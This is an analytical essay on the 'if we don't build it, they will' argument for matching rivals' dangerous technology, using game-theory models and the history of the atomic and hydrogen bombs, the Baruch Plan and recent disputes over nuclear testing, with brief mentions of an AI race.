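# Whether governments must adopt a dangerous technology once rivals do: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, gene editing and AI

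## The argument that a state must match its rivals

According to the matching argument, a state must adopt a decisive technology because its rivals will adopt it whatever they say. A decisive technology is one that would let its sole possessor defeat or coerce rivals before they could catch up or defend themselves. Fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States and Britain to work on their own during the Second World War, and officials have since used similar reasoning about the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons. More recently, the writer Jamie Metzl has warned of a genetic arms race between countries. Governments and researchers now argue over whether to race for superintelligent AI (a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work). Formal models of this question already exist.

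In conversation, people usually state the argument as "if we don't build it, they will." That sentence combines several claims about technology and about rival states, and a person can accept most of them and still reject the conclusion.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology is decisive.
2. At least one rival can build it.
3. Nobody can check a rival's promise not to build it.
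4. Falling behind is worse than sharing the danger. A state would rather live in a world where both sides have the technology than in one where only the rival does.

The conclusion is that the state must build the technology itself, without waiting.

A better tank does not give a state a decisive advantage, because rivals field their own within a few years. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that even superintelligent AI would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power, since gradual gains would give other states time to keep up.

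The third premise depends on verification, which means checking by inspection or intelligence that another state is keeping a promise not to build something. Verification works much better for some technologies than for others. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews a long list of attempts to ban or restrict inventions, from margarine in Canada to blinding laser weapons. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people badly want the technology and can develop it cheaply in small places that are hard to watch. Sandberg also judges that no ban on the list was completely effective. But the premise requires that a rival could reach a decisive capability before anyone noticed, which is much harder than breaking a ban somewhere.

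The fourth premise probably gets the least attention. It compares two bad outcomes, and which is worse depends on how expensive the technology is to build, what accidents and alarm abroad building it might cause, and what the rival could do with a monopoly.

The words "without waiting" also contain a hidden premise, which is that a state loses a lot if it waits until a rival has shown that a technology works and then copies it. This late-mover disadvantage is very large by definition when the technology is decisive, but it may be small when the technology is merely very useful. In that case, the sensible policy could be to keep good laboratories, watch the rival and build nothing yet.

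### Prediction, advice and justification

People use the argument to predict that states in this position will adopt the technology, or to advise a government to adopt it now. Governments that have already adopted it also use the argument to justify their decision, saying they had no choice.

Different evidence bears on each use. Every state that could have built a decisive weapon but declined is evidence against the prediction. It is evidence against the advice only if the state did no worse for declining, and even then the state may just have been lucky. Advice that is sound for each government individually can also be ruinous if they all follow it. The justification depends on what officials believed when they decided, and on whether they acted because of that belief. Governments have other reasons to want weapons, such as prestige, jobs and the momentum of an existing programme, and a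 foreign threat is a convenient public justification for all of them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a related point in a February 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that in almost any country's politics, a claim that the nation risks losing ground to an adversary can be a strong motive for domestic reform.

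People also mix these uses. An official predicts that a rival will build the technology and offers that prediction as a reason to build it too. If the rival's officials do the same, both predictions come true and each side can later cite the other as its reason, though neither has shown that the other would have built the technology anyway.

### Fear, imitation and selection

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how two governments get into this position without either wanting a fight. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A householder can usually put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. But before the First World War, Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and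 isolate colonies. When Germany built a large navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were.

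Governments that do not see the security dilemma make it worse. A state that regards its own arms as defensive will read the other side's alarm as a sign of bad intentions. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any country which felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Governments can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival's hostility. British leaders in the 1930s, thinking of how the previous war had started, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy. The security dilemma is therefore no general reason to trust rivals, but it does show that a state's own decision to build can change what a rival does. Those who argue for matching overlook this when they treat the rival's course as fixed.

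Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition leads states to imitate one another. With no world government to protect them, states that ignore methods that have worked for others fall behind. The main contenders therefore copy the military innovations of the most capable among them, and their weapons and even their strategies grow alike. A standard example is the spread of the Prussian general staff system after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870–71. In a later article, Waltz called nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest change of their kind in history, but held that international politics was still a "self-help arena". His argument describes a tendency among competitors, from which any one state may depart at a given time. Because it concerns copying what has already succeeded, it does not by itself justify building a weapon that no one has yet made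 work.

Dafoe's version of the argument, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, applies over decades or centuries. In his account, a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through", as he told 80,000 Hours. A community can at first live however it likes, but it needs resources to survive and spread, so it competes with other communities for them. Sooner or later it also meets a neighbour with an army. Once one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the rest must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Actual defeats can be rare, because leaders imagine a defeat and change course beforehand, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing aeroplanes. But a government that does this is acting on its beliefs about a rival, which can be wrong.

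Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the government gathered the makers of firearms in one place and paid them not to make any. Guns never disappeared from Tokugawa Japan, so Dafoe overstates the case in calling the technology lost, but the country did stay out of two centuries of European military development. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return within a year to conclude trade negotiations. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending with a government determined to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe concludes that Japan had a real choice, but only for as long as stronger powers left it alone.

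Japan's case supports the matching argument less than it first appears to. Protected by the sea, Japan abstained for about two hundred years, and after Perry it caught up fast enough to contest control of Asia within a few generations. Moving late brought a humiliation and a revolution, which were serious harms, but Japan survived as an independent state. Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, which should weaken the pressure to match rivals, though some clearly remains. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition between states makes leaders more willing to pursue policies that speed adoption. But they are writing about technology in general, and a government can feel that pressure and still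 decide against a particular weapon.

### The technological completion conjecture

People sometimes support the second premise with the broader claim that whatever can be invented will be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a careful version, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasons that neglected routes get easier as general knowledge and instruments improve, until even a tiny effort succeeds. On his view, funding choices can change when each capability arrives, but not which capabilities humanity eventually obtains.

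Bostrom presents this as a conjecture, which would be false if some physically possible capability were so hard to reach that even endless effort would not achieve it. It would also be false if people could develop some technology but never did, even though science continued.

Even if the conjecture is true, it falls well short of showing that a state must match its rivals. It doesn't specify when a technology will be built or by whom. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating machine, Difference Engine No. 2, in the late 1840s, and engineers finished building most of it only in 1991, although Sandberg notes that the machining of Babbage's day would probably have been good enough. The conjecture would also hold if only one laboratory in one country built the technology, and Bostrom is explicit that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. A government can therefore accept the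 conjecture and still see no reason to build the technology itself this decade. It may even see a reason to delay until there are defences against the technology. Sandberg points out that the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, and that vaccines could in principle have come before long sea voyages, sparing the Americas their epidemics.

### A worked example

In a simple model, two states each decide whether to build a dangerous technology or abstain, without knowing what the other has chosen. Each outcome has a score for how much a government would like it. If both abstain, each gets 3. If both build, each gets 1, because each has paid for something dangerous and neither has gained a lead. These two scores are the same for every technology, but the scores for building alone and abstaining alone vary.

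| Game | Both abstain | Both build | Building alone | Abstaining alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Abstain if the rival is more likely than not to abstain |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Abstain, whatever the rival does |

In game A the technology is decisive. If the rival abstains, the government gets 4 by building and 3 by abstaining. If the rival builds, the government gets 1 by building and 0 by abstaining. Building is better in both cases, so the government does not need to guess what the rival will do. Both sides therefore build and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither built. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

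In Game B, the reward for building alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because the technology endangers its owner or because the other side could still retaliate. A government now prefers to abstain if the rival abstains (3 against 2) and to build if the rival builds (1 against 0), so it has to estimate how likely the rival is to abstain. If that chance is p, abstaining is worth 3p on average and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Abstaining is therefore better when p is greater than one half.

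Jervis calls games of this kind Stag Hunts, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them may run off after a rabbit. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, and one who suspects that the others doubt him has the same reason to go. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to abstain if it is confident enough that the other will.

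Game C keeps the payoff for building alone at 2 but raises the payoff for abstaining alone to 1.5. Abstaining is now better whether the rival abstains (3 against 2) or builds (1.5 against 1), so it doesn't matter if the rival is lying about its intentions. The fourth premise is therefore false, and the argument fails. A technology could fit this pattern if it were costly, gave its owner only a modest advantage and were easy for a latecomer to copy.

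People who make the matching argument usually take p to be close to zero, meaning that the rival will build no matter what it declares. If that is right, building is the better choice in A and B but still the worse choice in C. One can resist the argument by disputing p, which requires evidence about the rival, or by disputing the score for abstaining alone, which requires evidence about the technology and one's own defences.

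The two interact. Write w for the score from building alone and s for the score from abstaining alone. When w is below 3 and s is below 1, abstaining is better if

p > (1 − s) / [(1 − s) + (3 − w)]

With the numbers of game B, the required chance is one half. It rises to nine in ten if abstaining alone is a catastrophe (−8 instead of 0), and falls to one in three if it is only a mild setback (0.5). Restraint therefore requires more trust when the technology is more decisive. Once w passes 3, the game turns into A and no amount of trust is enough, because a government certain of the rival's restraint would still gain by building.

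Jervis makes a corresponding point about history, that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of moving at the same time. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent because it was an island with stable politics, while Austria could not because it had strong powers all round it. The American dispute over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was partly about this too. Opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. They disagreed about s, and better intelligence about Soviet laboratories would not have settled that.

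Even in game A, inspection can make it rational for both states to abstain if it gives early warning. Suppose both promise to abstain, and each will start building as soon as it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats gets 1 if it is detected in time, because both end up building, and 4 if it is not. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q, against 3 for keeping the promise. Keeping it is better whenever q is above one third, so inspection can deter cheating even if it would miss more than half of it. But if sole possession were worth 30 instead of 4, q would have to exceed 27/29, about 93 per cent. Inspection also cannot guarantee what a later government will want, as Jervis notes, though it can give warning.

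If the payoff for building alone returns to 4 while the payoff for abstaining alone stays at 1.5, both building becomes the worst outcome, and the game is called Chicken. A state that is certain its rival will build does best to hold back, so the usual premise of the matching argument, that the rival will build, becomes a reason not to match. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will not yield. This game might describe a technology that is dangerous enough to its own makers.

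Governments sometimes lay out their choices this way, and they can leave out one of the outcomes. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain alone built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If Russia alone built, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better or worse off. Nicholson concluded in favour of the railway. Jervis, who reprints the passage, observes that it omits the possibility of neither side building, which is the outcome worth 3 in the example above.

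*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that the real problem is how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. This seems a fair warning against reading too much into a game's four scores. Real governments choose many times over many years, learn as they go, and rarely agree among themselves about the scores. The games are still useful for finding out which fact an argument depends on.

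### What to ask of each case

Governments have to estimate p and s. Jervis stresses that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the vulnerability they have. Between the wars, Britain and France faced the same Germany, but France saw it as a much greater threat than Britain did. Judging whether the matching argument was right about a given technology therefore depends partly on historical records of what the government believed its rival was doing, what the rival was actually doing, and what happened to states that could have built the technology but abstained. The last is the hardest to establish well, because a country that gave up a weapon while a powerful ally promised to defend it doesn't show how a state without that protection would have fared.

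## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Franklin Roosevelt. Szilard had realised in 1933 that a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom makes others split, could power an atomic bomb (Shaw, *A Towering Achievement of a Narrow Type*, 2026). Einstein warned Roosevelt that such a bomb might now be possible. He knew little about what Germany was doing, but reported that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over and that a Berlin institute was repeating American uranium experiments. Roosevelt appointed a committee with an initial budget of $6,000.

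The full matching argument came from Britain in March 1940, in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazi rule working at the University of Birmingham, estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare light form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb that could destroy the centre of a big city. They wrote that they knew of nobody else who had had the idea, but because the theory was all in print, they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. They warned that Britain would struggle to find out, because a plant for separating the uranium could be too small to attract attention.

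Frisch and Peierls argued that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb on a large scale, so the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so they thought Britain would be in intolerable danger if it waited to start until it knew that Germany had succeeded. They urged Britain to start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They doubted that Britain should use it that way, because it would kill large numbers of civilians.

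Frisch and Peierls badly underestimated the size of the effort. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the United States built factories in Tennessee to separate it, with a town for some 75,000 people beside them. A German plant on that scale would have been hard to hide from aerial photography. Frisch and Peierls had proposed other ways to check for a German bomb project, such as tracing German uranium purchases and finding out where Klaus Clusius was, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method.

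They also feared that a rumour about their work might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines". They thought Britain could make a German bomb more likely by being careless, so they asked for secrecy as well as speed.

Still, their advice is hard to fault given what they knew. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and Germany had excellent physicists and a supply of uranium. It was also already at war with Britain, so there was no German promise of restraint to weigh. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been among the worst outcomes imaginable. The matching argument was probably sound here, if it ever was. A British government committee endorsed the idea in 1941, and its findings helped to convince the US government. In 1942 the US Army took over the work, which became known as the Manhattan Project.

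### What Germany was doing

The German army started uranium research in 1939, before Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum. Over the winter of 1941–42 its weapons office reviewed the results, concluded that they would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and handed most of the work to a civilian research council. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the project, briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Speer recalled in his memoirs that the physicists expected nothing for three or four years, and that by the autumn he had dropped the idea of a bomb. Research continued on a small scale, mainly on a reactor. The physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. They made their last attempt in the spring of 1945, in a cellar at Haigerloch in southern Germany.

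Germany gave up on the bomb in the same year that the United States committed itself to building one. The historian Mark Walker has argued that scientists on both sides knew roughly the same things at the start of 1942. The two governments decided differently because their officials had different expectations of the war. German officers wanted weapons that would help within a year or two, while the Americans were planning for a longer fight and had far more industry to spare. Fear of an Allied bomb seems to have had little influence on German officials. When British captors told Heisenberg and nine colleagues about Hiroshima in August 1945, hidden microphones recorded their disbelief.

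The Allies learned all this late. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof. He had set up a mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the advancing armies and seize German scientists and papers. In November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read the files that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, had left in Strasbourg, which showed that the Germans were years behind. Goudsmit recalled in *Alsos* (1947) that he told an American officer it was good that the United States would not now have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

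Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. He left the project and went back to Britain after James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he described why his colleagues stayed. Most said they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others thought that it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers.

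Rotblat also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat published this recollection forty years later, but Groves said much the same at a government hearing in 1954. He testified that within about two weeks of taking charge, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

The German threat explains the start of the project much better than its continuation. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test in New Mexico, and no one in Washington was worried about a Japanese bomb project. But the United States still had a war with Japan to finish, and the government would have to account to Congress for the nearly $2 billion it had spent. In July Szilard, whose fear of Germany had helped start the project, circulated a petition arguing that the danger of atomic attack had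 passed and that the United States should not use the bomb against Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. About seventy scientists signed it.

### The Soviet bomb

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses to the discovery. He found none, and he saw that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that their governments were building a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

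Flerov's evidence was no firmer than Einstein's had been, but he was right. Szilard and others had persuaded Western physicists to stop publishing their results so that Germany couldn't learn from them, and Flerov, reading journals in Voronezh, inferred from the missing papers that the work was under way.

From the autumn of 1941, Soviet agents in London passed on British findings that a bomb was feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived at Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stalin authorised a small project in the autumn of 1942 but gave it overriding priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima had shown that the weapon worked. The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, used a close copy of the Nagasaki design. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet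 programme one to two years.

After overestimating Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, American officials underestimated the Soviet Union's. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recounts in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (*Scientific American*, 1975) that most American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb. It tested one four years and six weeks after the first American test. Yet nearly everyone in the government and Congress reacted as if the Soviet test were a great surprise. Many had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

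The four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb was worth much less in practice than Frisch and Peierls might have expected. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin, and the United States did not disarm it or force it to stop its own bomb programme. American leaders had moral and political reasons to hold back, but the stockpile was also small, at only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and a war against such a large country would have been long and bloody even with atomic weapons. Japan had surrendered within days of two atomic bombs, but it was already close to defeat, and the Soviet Union entered the war against it that same week.

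Later leaders who wanted the bomb gave reasons that had little to do with a race to be first. Shaw, reviewing Holloway's new history of nuclear weapons, quotes Mao Zedong's view that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing". Winston Churchill called the hydrogen bomb "a badge to the Royal Enclosure", the section of Ascot racecourse that admits only the socially approved. Britain would still have Churchill's motive even if no rival threatened it, whereas a state with Mao's motive might give up the bomb if something else protected it.

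### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed an alternative to a race. York credits the original idea to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and the physicist I. I. Rabi. In March 1946 a group of advisers including Oppenheimer reported to the State Department that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic industries, because the same mines and reactors could be used for power or bombs. The group recommended instead that an international authority own the dangerous plants. A state that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant or build one illegally, which would give other states time to respond.

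Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Harry Truman, presented the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a provision that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then work out controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from going any further.

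Each government wanted the other to take its risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether Stalin had stopped work on a bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one ten months earlier, and he would probably have refused any plan that let foreigners inspect Soviet industry. The United States did little to find out whether he would, and it exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific during the talks.

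The failure of Baruch's plan supports the premise that rivals could not verify a promise, at least for Stalin's Soviet Union in 1946. It would be a mistake to generalise from this, because Baruch was trying to control every mine and reactor in the world, and some promises are far easier to check, including the one that two American physicists proposed three years later. Radical schemes also had more support in those years than afterwards. Deudney points out in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that calls to remake world politics around the bomb were strongest before states had built large arsenals.

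### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion, in which the nuclei of heavy hydrogen join and release energy. Edward Teller, its most persistent advocate, wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that if such a weapon was possible, they could not prevent it, only delay it by some years. The idea had a low priority until the Soviet test. Then Teller and a few allies, including Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and Senator Brien McMahon, pressed for a crash programme. According to York, they argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, and that forgoing an American one would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

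The Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would endorse the programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. It would have hundreds of times the force of existing bombs, and once the ignition problem was solved, only the means of delivery would limit its size. The six members who signed the majority opinion warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and recommended that the United States renounce it unconditionally.

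They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building the weapon, and that if the Russians used one, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". They were not advising disarmament, since the same report called for more uranium and plutonium, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and continued work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient.

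Fermi and Rabi signed a separate opinion. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and suggested that the United States invite other countries to pledge with it not to build one. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because available instruments would very probably detect another power's test. According to the technical part of the committee's report, nobody could be confident that a design would work without testing it. A state that broke the pledge would therefore have to reveal itself before it had a usable weapon. Baruch's plan had required watching every mine, but this pledge required only instruments that could detect an enormous explosion. American aircraft had just detected the far smaller Soviet test by collecting its radioactive debris.

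Despite the pledge, a government could do years of theoretical work unnoticed, test once, and gain a lead over a country that had kept its word. How much that lead mattered depended on the time between a first test and a useful arsenal. York puts this at several years, and Fermi and Rabi also relied on the atomic stockpile for protection during that time.

The Commission was divided, though a majority sided with its advisers. Its memorandum to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, described a bomb that would obliterate 100 square miles or more. Truman gave the question to three officials, who met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who was present, recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and that when they all said yes, he replied that there was no choice. Truman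 announced that day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

Truman's question covered only the premise that a rival can build the technology. Nobody at the meeting had to explain what the Russians would do if the United States held back or how much damage a Soviet lead would cause, though the advisers had written a good deal on both points. Politics made it hard for him to decide otherwise. News of the proposal had leaked, McMahon and others in Congress were pushing for it, and the Soviet test and the communist victory in China were only months old. No American official ever proposed the Fermi-Rabi pledge to Moscow. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first full test to seek an agreement against such tests, but the administration rejected that too.

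The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in Moscow, had joined a theoretical group on it in 1948 and devised a workable design within months. York concludes that the two countries gave their programmes high priority at about the same time, between late 1949 and early 1950. The tests that followed differed greatly.

| Date | Country | Yield | Type |
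|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States ("Mike") | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb, too bulky to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States ("King") | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb without fusion |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | A few hundred kilotons | Partly fusion, with a design that limited its size |
| 1 March 1954 | United States ("Bravo") | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry |
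| November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb |

### Sakharov and York on restraint

Sakharov later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he considered what would have happened if the United States had held back. He thought nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the nuclear programme. They would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed on either way, to avoid the trap or exploit the mistake.

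Sakharov's account is the best evidence that a rival will build a weapon whatever the other side does. He worked inside the programme and had no reason to defend it by the time he wrote. But he was a junior scientist in 1950 who took no part in Stalin's discussions, and he judged the men involved mostly by their later orders. He was also describing only Stalin's regime, and Stalin died in March 1953. York thinks that Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were both more seriously interested in arms agreements than their predecessors. If American restraint had delayed the weapon until they were in power, they might have been able to reach an agreement on it, though York gives this much less than an even chance.

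In his main argument, York assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, as Sakharov says, and asks what the United States would have lost. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet programme runs exactly as it did. The United States continues to improve its atomic bombs, learns from the Soviet test of August 1953 that the Soviet Union is making progress with fusion, and then starts a crash programme. If that programme had taken as long as the real one did after January 1950, the United States would have had a hydrogen bomb in April 1956, about five months after the Soviet Union.

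York thinks it would have come sooner, perhaps by September 1955. By 1953 the Americans would have had data from boosting tests. They would also have had much better computers, since machines such as MANIAC and UNIVAC came into full use only around the time of the Mike test. In any case, a few months would hardly have mattered, because both sides would have needed years to turn a prototype into an arsenal, and the United States had more capacity to produce weapons. In the meantime, it would have had a large atomic stockpile and the 500-kiloton bomb.

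The case York considers most likely is even better for the United States. He argues that the Mike explosion told Soviet scientists that a much more powerful design existed, and that its fallout may have helped them work out what it was. Without that stimulus, the Soviet test might have slipped to 1957 or 1958, and the Americans would still have tested such a design first. The fallout claim has not held up well. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after an American test to analyse it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Still, simply knowing that something works helps an imitator, and the Soviet physicists did abandon an older, unworkable design and find the right one within about a year and a half of Mike.

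York wrote knowing how the race ended. In January 1950 nobody in Washington knew that the favoured American design would fail, that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam would find a better one in 1951, or that the Soviet Union would take until 1955 to do the same. Fuchs had taken part in wartime discussions of the hydrogen bomb, so when he confessed to spying that month, officials had some reason to fear a Soviet head start. York also says little about politics. Americans came close to panic when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and a Soviet hydrogen bomb with no American equivalent might have done much more damage to the government of the day and to its allies' confidence.

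York seems to be right on the military question. The advisers made the same argument in 1949, without hindsight, when they pointed to the atomic stockpile. Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities with the weapons it already has, a bomb a thousand times larger adds less military power than its size would lead one to expect. York's argument is also compatible with Sakharov's recollection, which puts p, the chance that the rival abstains, near zero. Even then, a government should abstain if abstaining alone is no worse for it than both sides building, and York's worst case comes close to meeting that condition. The American advocates of 1950 were probably right that Stalin would not abstain, but the crash programme gave the United States little additional security.

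### Testing "on an equal basis"

President Donald Trump applied the same reasoning to nuclear tests in October 2025. The United States had not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. It had signed but never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. On 30 October Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The next day he told CBS News, as quoted by RFE/RL, "we're gonna test, because they test and others test."

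It was unclear what he had ordered. Within days Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department maintains the warheads, said that "these are not nuclear explosions", as the Hoover Institution records. In February 2026, however, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States was ready to carry out small nuclear explosions to match those of China and Russia, according to *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026). Yeaw ruled out a return to explosions like Mike, but said that the country would not stay at "an intolerable disadvantage".

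In 2019 the head of the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" conducting very small nuclear tests (CSIS, *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*). On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). China called the charge groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

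Outside experts have not been able to settle the matter. The treaty's monitoring network recorded two tiny seismic events that day, twelve seconds apart. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the network, said it can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more and that these events were far below that level. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit an explosion or a natural earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

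DiNanno said that China had also muffled its tests by exploding the devices in large underground cavities. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that this can shrink the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, such as the granite at China's test site. A 400-ton explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The treaty would let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states, including the United States and China, ratify it.

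Fermi and Rabi had relied on nobody being able to hide a hydrogen bomb test. The tests now in dispute are small enough to hide, but they are also much less useful. According to the National Academies study, explosions under 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve some designs. A country might gain something from a series of these tests, but they seem unlikely to give it a decisive weapon.

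Supporters of the order think American restraint has nonetheless put the country at a disadvantage. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a research group in Virginia, argues that the end of testing held American weapons at their 1992 performance, while China, which continued testing, rose from inferiority to at least near parity. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of secret tests, because China tested openly until 1996 and could have learned much of what it needed by then.

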